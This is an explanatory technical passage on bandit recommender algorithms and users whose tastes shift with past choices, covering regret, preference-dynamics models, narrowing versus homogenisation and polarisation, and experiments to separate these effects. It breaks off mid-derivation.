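# Bandit recommenders and users whose tastes change with what they have chosen: models, learning guarantees and the risk of narrowing taste

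## What is a bandit recommender, and what changes when taste depends on past choices?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. The items may be films, news headlines, songs, products or short videos. In each round, the system shows something, the person takes it or passes it over, and the system updates its estimates. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, call this a feedback loop because people's choices supply the data on which the system trains, and the system's output then influences what people choose.

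Most recommendation algorithms model only half of that loop, learning from choices but treating the taste behind them as constant. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) gives the example of matrix factorisation, a popular method that fills the gaps in a single table of users' ratings as though those ratings did not change over time. The standard bandit algorithms make the same assumption.

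### Learning by trying

A bandit is a learning problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of that action. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently, so the actions are called "arms". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. When a visitor arrives, the site picks one headline to show and records whether the visitor clicks. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

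So the site has to try headlines it knows little about (exploration) as well as show the one that has done best so far (exploitation), and a round used for one can't be used for the other. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes this conflict to the fact that, in a bandit, the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes. Many recommenders in use do not explore. According to *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026), the common neural-network designs learn only from historical data and can get stuck on a poor policy.

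A contextual bandit also receives information about the visitor, such as location or device, before it chooses an arm, and it learns which arm suits which context. News and music services have used such systems for years. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a live test in which one picked page layouts for an online shop.

Regret is the standard measure of how well a bandit learns: the reward lost against a stated benchmark over all rounds. In the basic case the benchmark is the best single arm. If that arm pays μ* on average, and the arm shown in round t pays μ(a_t), then the regret after T rounds is

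R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose a site has three headlines, which visitors click with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but these probabilities are unknown to the site. Always showing the first headline would bring 5 expected clicks over ten rounds. Suppose the site instead shows each headline twice, then uses the last four rounds to show whichever got the most clicks. The six trial rounds bring 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2 expected clicks. If the 0.5 headline does best in the trials, the last four rounds bring 2 more, and the regret is 5 − 4 = 1. If the 0.3 headline does best, the last four rounds bring only 1.2, and the regret is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8.

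A greedy site, which shows each headline once and from then on always the one with the highest average, risks more. Half the time the best headline gets no click on its single trial. If the 0.3 headline alone gets one, its average never falls back to zero, so the best headline is never shown again. The site then loses 0.2 of a click in every further round, so its regret is linear: 1.9 after ten rounds and about 200 after a thousand. Researchers want a good algorithm to have sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per round goes to zero. UCB1 achieves this by adding a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to each arm's average, where n is the number of times it has tried the arm, and then showing the arm with the highest total. An arm can therefore have the highest total because it has done well or because it has had few trials. Slivkins shows that with K arms, UCB1's expected regret grows no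 faster than about √(KT log T).

The headline example above is a stochastic bandit because each arm's reward comes from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards may change in any way from round to round, as if an opponent picked them, and the usual benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight. That benchmark does not account for how different past choices would have changed the user's taste.

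### When one choice changes the next

Taste depends on past choices when a person's chance of choosing an item changes with what they chose before. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies a general version, in which a user picks from a menu of several items by a rule the recommender does not know. Three of its terms are also useful in much simpler cases. An item distribution gives the share of choices that goes to each item, such as 60% comedy and 40% drama. The simplex is the set of all such distributions, which for two items is a line running from all-comedy to all-drama and for three items is a triangle. A memory vector is the point on the simplex that records a person's past selections, with recent ones weighted more if memory is discounted.

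Entropy measures how evenly choices are spread over items. If the items' shares of the choices are p_1, …, p_n, the entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. An even split between two genres has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.72 bits, and choosing only one genre gives 0 bits.

In a made-up example, a service shows a person one comedy and one drama every evening, and the person picks one. The chance of picking the comedy is (1 + comedies chosen so far) ÷ (2 + number of previous evenings). Ana and Ben both start with a 50% chance of picking the comedy. On the first evening, Ana picks the comedy and Ben picks the drama. Suppose each then keeps picking the same genre.

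| Evening | Ana has chosen | Ana's chance of comedy | Ben has chosen | Ben's chance of comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | 1/2 | nothing yet | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 comedy | 2/3 | 1 drama | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 comedies | 3/4 | 2 dramas | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 comedies | 4/5 | 3 dramas | 1/5 |

Runs like these are common. The chance of three comedies in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the chance of three dramas is the same, so half of all such users have an unbroken run after three evenings. If their taste stayed fixed at 1/2, a quarter of them would.

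Ana chose comedy all three times in the log. Her chance of choosing it was 50% before the first evening and is now 80%. If her taste were fixed, those two chances would be equal, and the share of comedies in her log would estimate them more accurately as the log grew. Here, her taste changes with her choices according to a rule called Pólya's urn. Under this rule, each user's share of comedies settles down in the long run, but the value it settles at is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After a thousand evenings the service would have a very precise estimate of Ana's share, but that share would depend on how her history happened to go. If she started again, it would almost certainly settle at a different value.

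Exploration can also change the user's tastes. Suppose the service tests its comedies by filling the first menu with two of them. Ana has to pick a comedy, and on the second evening her chance of picking another is 2/3. The trial has changed the taste it was meant to measure, whereas a trial in the slot-machine problem loses at most one round's reward and leaves the machine unchanged. The adversarial bandit does not account for this change. Its benchmark adds up what another arm would have earned on the same sequence of rewards, assuming that playing that arm would not have changed the sequence.

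Real people need not behave like the urn. Someone who has watched three comedies may well be sick of them. Whether past choices strengthen or weaken a taste, the recommender faces much the same difficulty, because the log mixes the person's initial tastes with the effects of earlier rounds.

### Drift from outside and change from within

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as the season, ageing or the birth of a child. Bandit theorists call a problem restless if rewards change over time whatever the learner does, and rested if an arm's reward changes because the learner has used it. *Discrepancy-Based Algorithms for Non-Stationary Rested Bandits* (2017) gives the restless example of slot machines that somebody services or replaces between plays. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) classes a listener's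 boredom with a genre that keeps coming up as rested, and a news story going stale as restless.

For drift from outside there is a sensible remedy, which is to stop trusting old data. Naghdi and Baheri (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, sort the usual methods into sliding windows, which keep only recent observations, discounting, which lets old ones fade, and restarts, which wipe the slate at intervals. Designs from 2026 use or refine all this:

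- The simulations in *RIE-Greedy* (2026) keep only the latest month and a half of data, about 4,500 observations, to match the refresh cycle of a real email campaign.
- *ParetoBandit* (2026), which routes requests to language models and does not recommend items, shrinks the weight of old observations geometrically; a version that never forgets may need hundreds or thousands of new observations to correct a stale estimate.
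- Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, restore uncertainty only where predictions have suddenly gone wrong, so that a filmgoer's move from action to romance does not erase what the system knows about that person's liking for a good story.
- Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, divide the week into 35 periods and learn how preferences vary across them, which suits a person who wants the office on Monday morning and the gym on Saturday.
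- Naghdi and Baheri themselves correct old rewards for the estimated drift and then reuse them. When the environment switched among three recurring states, a method that stores what it learned in each state and reloads it brought regret down to 57.6, against 140.6 for the best forgetting method.

In each of these designs, the change comes from outside and the learner has to keep up with it. For Ana, a sliding window would drop the early evenings and correctly estimate that she now picks comedy about 80% of the time. But to decide what to show tomorrow, the service also needs to know how tomorrow's menu will change her taste, and a better estimate of her current taste does not show this. If the service responds to the 80% by showing mostly comedy, her choices will keep confirming the estimate. Forgetting old data does not solve this problem, because the service also influenced her recent choices.

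Seznec and colleagues study the special case in which rewards can only fall. They report an earlier finding that the leading algorithms for restless bandits do poorly when the learner's choices cause the decay. Their own algorithm comes close to the best possible regret whether the decay is caused by the learner or happens regardless, without being told which. The problem is harder when both kinds of decay occur together. One arm may soon lose its value whether or not anyone uses it, while another keeps its value until use wears it out. It may be better to use the first arm now, even if its reward is lower, and save the second for later. That depends on how quickly the second arm would wear out, which the learner can discover only by using it. Seznec and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, every learning strategy has a case of this sort in which it loses at least about T/8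 over T rounds. This regret is linear even with only two arms and no noise. They also cite a proof that the problem is harder still when rewards rise with use, as Ana's liking for comedy does.

Separating the two kinds of change requires a baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose comparing the shifts a recommender induces with "natural" shifts, which they approximate by estimating how preferences would evolve if the system recommended at random. Random recommendation is a reasonable approximation to having no recommender, but it isn't quite neutral. Ana and Ben, for example, drifted apart even though their service treated both genres equally every evening. Some changes that seem to be caused by the algorithm would have happened under any menu, so a fair account attributes to the recommender only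 the difference from the baseline.

### Narrowing, homogenisation and polarisation

Critics of recommenders worry about three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Narrowing means that one person chooses or likes a smaller variety of things. Homogenisation means that different people's choices or tastes become more alike. Polarisation means that people in a population move towards opposed positions.

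Suppose a service has four genres, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 4 (darkest), and four users who each watch a single genre. Here are two things that might happen to them.

| Person | At the start | If everyone moves to the middle | If the group splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | all genre 1 | half genre 2, half genre 3 | all genre 1 |
| Farid | all genre 2 | half genre 2, half genre 3 | all genre 1 |
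| Grace | all genre 3 | half genre 2, half genre 3 | all genre 4 |
| Hugo | all genre 4 | half genre 2, half genre 3 | all genre 4 |
| Entropy of each person's choices | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Entropy of all choices pooled | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When everyone moves to the middle, each person's variety rises from one genre to two. But the four people are now indistinguishable, and genres 1 and 4 have lost all their audience. Barlacchi and colleagues use "diversity paradox" to mean a rise in individual variety alongside a fall in collective variety. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which recommendations had this effect on sales.

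Pooled entropy, in the last row, falls from 2 bits to 1 whether the four users converge or split into camps, so a platform that tracked only this figure could not tell homogenisation from polarisation. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses two measures that can distinguish them. Inter-user diversity is the variance, across people, of the average genre each one consumes. Intra-user diversity is the variance within one person's consumption, averaged over people. At the start the users' averages are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so inter-user diversity is 1.25 and intra-user diversity is 0. If the users all move to the middle, inter-user diversity falls to 0 and intra-user diversity rises to 0.25. If they split into camps, inter-user diversity rises to 2.25 and intra-user diversity stays at 0.

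In the split, Eva and Farid have also become exactly alike, and so have Grace and Hugo. Homogenisation within camps can occur alongside polarisation between them, which is a reason to check which people a study compared before accepting its conclusion.

A study's baseline also matters. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) defines homogenisation relative to the same platform without recommended content. Comparing users with how they were a year earlier would be a different test, since they may grow more alike even without recommendations, for example because everyone has been talking about the same series.

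### What people see, choose and like

Each of these harms can also affect what a person is shown, what they choose, or what they like. A recommender can change the first two without changing the person's tastes.

Suppose Ana likes comedies and dramas equally, so she is as likely to pick any one film as any other. From a menu of two comedies and two dramas, she picks a drama half the time. From a menu of three comedies and one drama, she picks the drama a quarter of the time. The entropy of her choices falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so by the definition above her choices have narrowed, even though her taste has not changed. Bringing back the balanced menu tests whether her taste has changed. If she returns to choosing dramas half the time, only her exposure had changed. If she stays below half, her taste has changed, and going back to the old menu will not undo that at once.

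Platforms seldom run that check, and their logs cannot replace it. The logs record what the system showed and what the person picked, but what the person likes has to be inferred. Carroll and colleagues do not observe preferences, so they infer them from choices by assuming a known form for how people choose from a list. Anwar and colleagues measure what people consume, and distinguish this from what a system recommends. A finding about what people are shown, what they pick or what they like does not carry over to the other two without further argument. In the urn example, each pick raises Ana's liking for the genre she picked, so a skewed menu would change her taste if it stayed in place long enough.

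## How do past selections change what people choose next?

Pólya's urn is only one possible model of how people respond to past selections. Researchers have proposed several others, and their predictions differ even in the simplest case, where a service keeps showing the same item. Depending on the model, the person may grow fond of the item, come to dislike it, tire of it, or lose interest in the whole service.

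Many of these rules represent an item as a list of numbers v, such as how funny, violent or fast-paced a film is, and a person's taste as a list u of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the person's liking for the item, written ⟨u, v⟩, which is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it.

### Attraction towards what was consumed

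The simplest rule moves taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards each item:

new u = u + γ(v − u).

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a well-known 1968 demonstration, someone attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag, and the other students went from hostile to friendly. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each extra showing raised a shape's rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

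Suppose Ana's taste is half comedy and half drama, and γ is 0.1. One comedy raises the comedy share to 0.55, ten in a row raise it to 0.83, and it approaches 1 if she keeps watching only comedies. Each showing multiplies the weight of her original taste by 0.9, so after 44 showings less than 1% of it is left and her taste is effectively a discounted memory vector. In the urn model, each additional comedy changes her taste less as her history grows.

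This formula does not depend on whether the person likes an item, so someone who hates horror films moves towards them as steadily as a fan does. Lankireddy and colleagues also assume that recommendations move a person's taste towards what is recommended, whereas in the next rule taste can move towards or away from it, depending on what the person already thinks.

### Towards liked items, away from disliked ones

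Psychologists use "biased assimilation" for people's tendency to accept messages they agree with and to react against messages they don't. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, turn it into the rule

new u = u + η⟨u, v⟩v, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets the strength of the influence. The rescaling expresses an assumption that everyone has the same total amount of concern to divide among topics. If ⟨u, v⟩ is positive, the person moves towards the item, and if it is negative, the person moves away.

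Suppose a service keeps showing the same political commentator to Ana, who mildly likes him, and to Ben, who mildly dislikes him. Liking ranges from −1 to 1, and η is 1.

| Showings so far | Ana's liking | Ben's liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Each time the commentator is shown, the part of a person's taste that lies along the commentator's vector doubles, the rest stays the same, and the result is rescaled. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) prove that when an item is shown repeatedly, a person's taste converges to the item if they liked it at the start and to its exact opposite if they disliked it. If they were exactly indifferent, their taste doesn't change.

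One message shown to everybody can therefore produce two camps. Hązła and colleagues prove that even random messages split a population with evenly spread views into two equal groups with opposite views. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) study a wider family of such rules in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*. In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) prove that polarisation also occurs when people influence one another, however many topics they discuss.

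These theorems hold for people who follow the rule, but the evidence that real people follow it is mixed. Hązła and colleagues cite social media experiments in which encountering opposing opinions made people's beliefs more polarised, and other research in which it reduced polarisation. Their formula also implies that a message and its exact opposite have the same effect on any given person, which they concede may look cynical.

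### Satiation and recovery

Under both rules above, showing people something they like makes them like it more. Satiation has the opposite effect: enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers after a break. A minimal version, made up here for illustration, tracks how sated a person is with an item:

new s = δ(s + x), enjoyment = a − κs,

where x is 1 if the person has just had the item and 0 otherwise, δ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next evening, a is the enjoyment of a fresh item, and κ is the cost of being sated. Take a = 8, κ = 2 and δ = 1/2. On successive evenings with the same series, enjoyment is 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, and it levels off at 6. After one evening off it is back to 7, and after two it is 7.5. Repetition makes the series less enjoyable, though in this example never worthless.

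Theorists disagree about what makes rewards fall. In the rotting bandits of Seznec and colleagues, an arm's reward depends on how many times the learner has used it, and never recovers. In other models, it depends on the time since the arm was last used.

Several experiments collected by Curmei and colleagues show enjoyment fading. On 100-point scales, students were 4.5 points less happy with a sticker after three days, listeners liked a song 15 points less at one minute than at ten seconds, and viewers liked a painting about 12 points less over three 15-second viewings. Curmei and colleagues interpret these as hedonic adaptation, a return to a personal baseline ū whatever the person consumes:

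new u = u + γ(ū − u).

A drift to baseline is not quite the same as satiation, because it needs only time rather than repeated exposure. In these experiments, time and exposure increased together.

Curmei and colleagues also model operant conditioning, in which people repeat what has rewarded them. Taste moves towards an item that turned out better than the person's recent average, and towards the item's opposite if it turned out worse. In their simulations, repeating one item makes taste swing back and forth. Liking grows at first because each showing is better than the person expects. Once expectations catch up, a slight disappointment moves taste away from the item, and further disappointments follow until the person is indifferent. The cycle restarts once expectations have fallen far enough. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in the psychological literature, and they did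 not test any of their three models on platform data.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of fixed taste in a bandit setting. It recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to read comic strips from five series and score each strip from 1 to 9. Two series were political, and the others were about family life, office life and gags. Some participants were randomly assigned to one of two preset sequences, which contained each series equally often but in a different order. If tastes were fixed, a series should get the same average score in either sequence. For one series, the averages differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84) in a session of under 30 minutes.

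That is good evidence that recent items affect enjoyment, but it is consistent with more than one rule, since both boredom and growing familiarity depend on order. Liu and colleagues chose comics because few people have strong feelings about them, so recommendations may have less effect on firmer tastes, such as those in music.

### Willingness to engage with anything at all

A run of clickbait may put people off clicking on anything. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, describe this with a single number q, the person's general willingness to engage. Item i has an appeal of its own, r_i, and a level b_i to which willingness would tend if the person saw nothing else:

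chance of a click = q × r_i, new q = (1 − λ)q + λb_i.

Suppose q starts at 1 and λ is 0.1. A clickbait headline has r = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and a solid one has r = 0.3 and b = 0.9. On the first showing, the clickbait gets a click 50% of the time and the solid headline 30% of the time. If the site shows the same headline every time, the clickbait gets fewer clicks from the ninth showing on than the solid headline would. In the long run its click rate falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, compared with 27% for the solid headline. Because q multiplies the appeal of every item, a fall in q makes a person click less without changing which items they prefer, so it isn't a narrowing of taste.

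Google's research on search advertising inspired this rule. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones (ad blindness) or to notice them more after seeing good ones (sightedness). Comparing users of an altered ad system with users of the normal one would not settle this, since different ads get different click rates from the first day. They solved the problem in two ways:

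- After the altered system had run for some time, they gave both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before.
- To follow the change as it happened, they also gave the altered ads each day to a fresh random sample from the normal system. They compared this sample with people who had seen the altered ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only one had a history with them.

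Their data cover ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and such studies usually ran for about three months. In each case, people's propensity to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly the form

change after time t = α(1 − e^(−βt)),

where α is the final change and β the speed, which was about the same in all ten. Khosravi and colleagues show that their rule produces the same curve if one item is repeated, with α = b − q_0 and β = −log(1 − λ), where q_0 is the starting willingness. The conference paper behind this work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on earlier. Google went on to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

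This rule has the strongest evidence from a working platform of any in this section, but only for populations. Hohnhold and colleagues measured whole groups, whose average can change smoothly even if individuals change abruptly. The same curve would appear if each person who still noticed ads had the same chance every day of suddenly ceasing to notice them.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) repeated the design on LinkedIn's news feed in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. They kept about a million members at each of several ad densities for around three months, and compared them with members who saw that density only occasionally. Over time, members shown frequent ads became less likely to click on each one, and members shown few ads became more likely to. These slow changes were much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the density. Daily visitors' behavior settled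 quickly, but less active members were still changing when the three months ended, so a short test would miss part of the response.

### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Many services show a predicted rating next to an item, which can influence the rating people then give. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments on this effect. In one, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode. Some were told that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others that it had predicted 4.5, but both numbers were invented. Viewers who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations.

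The effect also appeared in an experiment with real predictions. Each of 197 people saw either a genuine prediction of their rating for a show, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Relative to the genuine prediction, people who saw a raised one rated their show about half a star higher than people who saw a lowered one. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes with predictions shifted by various amounts, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of shift.

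Much of the number's effect seems to arise when people work out what rating to give, rather than through a change in what they like. In the first experiment, some viewers saw the number only after the episode, when it could no longer affect their enjoyment. They gave 2.88 stars after a low number and 3.43 after a high one, and this effect did not differ significantly from that in the groups who saw the number beforehand. When the experimenters described the recommender as an early version still under test, the low and high groups no longer differed significantly.

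*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, later found that graphical displays of predicted ratings distort users' ratings less than numerical ones do, though no design tested removed the bias. The bias arose partly because the prediction and the user's answer were on compatible scales. It matters for learning even if taste stays the same, because the distorted ratings become the system's next inputs, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out.

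### Why logs rarely identify the rule

Someone who mostly plays jazz may like it more than other music, or may have been shown more of it. An analyst who also has records of what each person was shown can try to correct for this. But a working recommender shows jazz mainly to people who already play it, so the log contains few jazz lovers who were shown mostly rock for comparison.

A deeper problem remains even when menus are perfectly balanced. In the service whose users follow Pólya's urn, each user chooses between one comedy and one drama every evening. Suppose a second service offers the same menus to users whose tastes never change. Each of these users has a fixed chance p of picking the comedy, and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population.

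On the first service, the chance of three comedies in a row is 1/4, as before. On the second it is the average of p³ over all users, which is also 1/4. The sequence comedy, drama, comedy has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 on the first service, and the average of p²(1 − p), again 1/12, on the second. In general, any particular sequence of n picks that includes k comedies has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! on both services. So nobody can tell from such logs, however many picks and users they cover, whether picking comedies made people like them or whether those people liked comedies all along, even though recommendations can change taste only on the first service.

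General willingness to engage is similarly hard to measure, because click rates show only the product q × r. If every item were twice as appealing and every user half as willing to click, the logs would look the same. Khosravi and colleagues note that this ambiguity does no harm to a system designed only to maximize clicks, which needs only the product. But it matters to anyone who wants to know whether users have tired of the service or were never very interested.

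### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One evening of randomised menus is enough to tell the two comedy services apart. On the first evening, a random half of the users get a menu of two comedies, and the rest get two dramas. On the second evening, everyone gets one of each. If tastes are fixed, half of each group will pick the comedy. If tastes follow the urn, two-thirds of the first group will pick it and one-third of the second. Real effects may be far smaller, and the service would need about 9,800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points. Picking from a menu with only one genre may also affect taste less than choosing freely between genres.

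Netflix has run something close to the first half of such an experiment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen others. This measures how extra exposure changes viewing. To test whether it also changes taste, Netflix could then give all the groups the same recommendations, as Hohnhold and colleagues did with ads, and see whether the groups still differed.

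The service would also have to stop its algorithm from using what it learned during the first phase. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment with a platform campaign to promote social good. As a lasting side effect, the campaign made the platform more engaging. The evidence, including shifts in the categories that filled people's feeds, suggests that the recommender had learned from behaviour during the campaign. A change in what people do can therefore outlast an intervention because the recommender now shows them different items, even if their tastes are the same.

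*SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated users, built on language models, pages of recommendations that contained only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. They came to rate action and horror films higher, especially after more than 20 pages. The simulator can therefore reproduce an exposure effect, but this is not evidence about how people respond.

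With human users, the full experiment would randomly assign some people to a month of jazz-heavy menus and others to balanced ones, after a short test of everyone's initial taste. Both groups would then get identical balanced menus for several weeks, with no predicted ratings on display and the option of picking nothing. The rules predict different results:

| Rule | Jazz-heavy group just after the month, compared with the other group | During the balanced weeks |
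|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste | No difference | No difference |
| Attraction | Picks more jazz, whatever its members liked before | Gap shrinks if being shown music is what attracts people; on average it lasts if picking music is |
| Biased assimilation | Early jazz fans pick more jazz, early dislikers less | Gap lasts or widens |
| Satiation | Picks less jazz | Gap closes as the appetite for jazz returns |
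| General willingness | Picks more or less of everything, with jazz's share unchanged | Overall rates converge |

Several rules may operate at once. For example, if boredom cancels growing familiarity, the two groups could look the same just after the month even though taste has changed. The balanced weeks would help reveal the change, because boredom should fade within days and leave the effect of familiarity.

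## What happens when a recommender treats a changing taste as fixed?

Under the rules in the previous section, users' tastes respond to what they see, so a recommender that treats taste as fixed is changing the tastes it is estimating. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse what happens when a standard bandit makes recommendations to a user whose taste shifts towards whatever it shows.

### A bandit that moves the taste it estimates

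Their recommender is a linear bandit, which assumes that an item with features w earns an average reward of ⟨w, ψ⟩, where ψ is the user's taste. The system does not know ψ, so it keeps an estimate θ. Each round has four steps:

1. The system recommends item k with probability proportional to exp(a⟨w_k, θ⟩). This is a softmax policy, and a is its sharpness. At a = 0 every item is equally likely, and as a grows, the item with the highest estimated reward takes almost all the recommendations.
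2. The user returns a reward of ⟨w_k, ψ⟩ plus random noise.
3. The system refits θ by least squares: it picks the θ that minimises the total squared gap between predicted and actual rewards, with a small penalty on large values. Old rewards count as much as new ones, which makes sense only if ψ is fixed.
4. The user's taste moves towards the item by the attraction rule, new ψ = ψ + β(w_k − ψ).

The fraction β shrinks over time. Lankireddy and colleagues justify this with research in which early experiences shaped people's preferences most.

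Take a service with one comedy, at w = +1, and one drama, at w = −1. Ana's taste is a number between −1 and 1, and she starts at 0.1, a slight liking for comedy. Let a = 2 and β = 1/(t + 1) in round t, and leave out the noise and the penalty. Ana's taste is then the plain average of her starting taste and everything the service has shown her, and the service's estimate is the average of the tastes she had when she gave her ratings. The chance of a comedy is 1/(1 + e^(−2aθ)). This is what happens if the first three recommendations are comedies:

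| Round | Estimate | Chance of a comedy | Ana's taste before | Ana's taste after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 86% | 0.78 | |

If Ana's taste had stayed at 0.1, the estimate would have stayed there too, and the service would have kept showing comedies 60% of the time. If the first recommendation had been a drama, her taste would have dropped to −0.45, so that first random choice affected her taste more than her initial preference did.

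### Averaging out the chance

In round t, the estimate and the taste each move by roughly 1/(t + 1) times the sum of an average change, which depends on the current state, and a random part that averages zero. Lankireddy and colleagues use a standard technique that replaces this sequence with a smooth curve that follows only the average change. The technique works if the step sizes add up to infinity, so that the process cannot stall, and the sum of their squares is finite, so that the randomness fades. Steps of 1/(t + 1) meet both conditions.

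For the two-item service, the curve obeys

θ′ = ψ − θ,
ψ′ = ρ(tanh(aθ) − ψ),

where the prime marks a rate of change. The term tanh(aθ) is the average item on show, that is, the chance of a comedy minus the chance of a drama. The number ρ is the user's speed of change relative to the learner's: in the long run, β is about ρ/(t + 1). Bigger catalogues have equations of the same form, with a matrix in the first one that depends on how often the system recommends each item.

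The movement stops only when θ = ψ and ψ equals the average item on show. With two items, the common value y therefore solves

y = tanh(ay).

The two-item equations cannot cycle, because a cycle would keep the area inside it constant, and these equations shrink the area of any region of starting points at the constant rate 1 + ρ. Every path therefore settles at a resting point. For larger catalogues, Lankireddy and colleagues prove that resting points exist and always lie somewhere between the items on offer. In their simulations, paths settle at these points.

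### Why accurate predictions do not reveal the influence

Once Ana's taste settles, the average of her past tastes converges to the same value, so the service's estimate ends up correct. It eventually predicts her ratings as well as the noise allows, with the same errors as if her taste had never moved. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *When Online Algorithms Influence the Environment*, say that a learner in this position "asymptotically tracks" its environment.

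At a = 2, a taste that settles on the comedy side ends up at 0.957. Suppose Ana's taste has settled there, while Bea's has been fixed at 0.957 all her life. The service shows each of them comedies 98% of the time and collects the same average ratings from both. Their early logs differ because only Ana's ratings for comedy rose. But a service that checks only its current accuracy would miss this difference, and a rise in ratings could also have a cause outside the service.

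Reward and regret are also poor warnings of narrowing taste. At a resting point y, the average reward per round is y × tanh(ay) = y². This is zero for a user with perfectly balanced taste and 0.92 for Ana at 0.957, so narrowing her taste counts as success by the service's own measure. Regret against the best single item is zero for the balanced user, even though neither genre gives that user any reward on average. It is about 0.04 per round for Ana, whose average reward is far higher. Like the adversarial benchmark, this comparison takes the user's taste at each round as given.

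The same oversight appears in more general form in *performative prediction*, the study of models whose predictions change the data they learn from. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if a learner's average regret goes to zero, an even mixture of all the models it has produced becomes stable, meaning that no other model would do noticeably better on the data that this mixture brings about. This definition of stability doesn't account for the quite different data that another model might have brought about.

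### Two opposite items and a tipping point

How far Ana's taste goes depends on a. The curve tanh(ay) has slope a at zero and flattens out farther away. If a is 1 or less, the curve meets the line y only at zero. If a is greater than 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line and also crosses it once on each side of zero.

| Sharpness a | Stable long-run tastes | Recommendations going to the favoured item | Entropy of recommendations |
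|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 50% (no favourite) | 1 bit |
| 1.2 | ±0.659 | 83% | 0.66 bits |
| 1.5 | ±0.858 | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| 2 | ±0.957 | 98% | 0.15 bits |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 99.7% | 0.03 bits |

The middle point y = 0 still solves the equation when a is above 1, but no real user would stay there. To see this, replace tanh(aθ) by aθ, which is accurate for small θ. The equations become

θ′ = −θ + ψ,
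ψ′ = ρaθ − ρψ.

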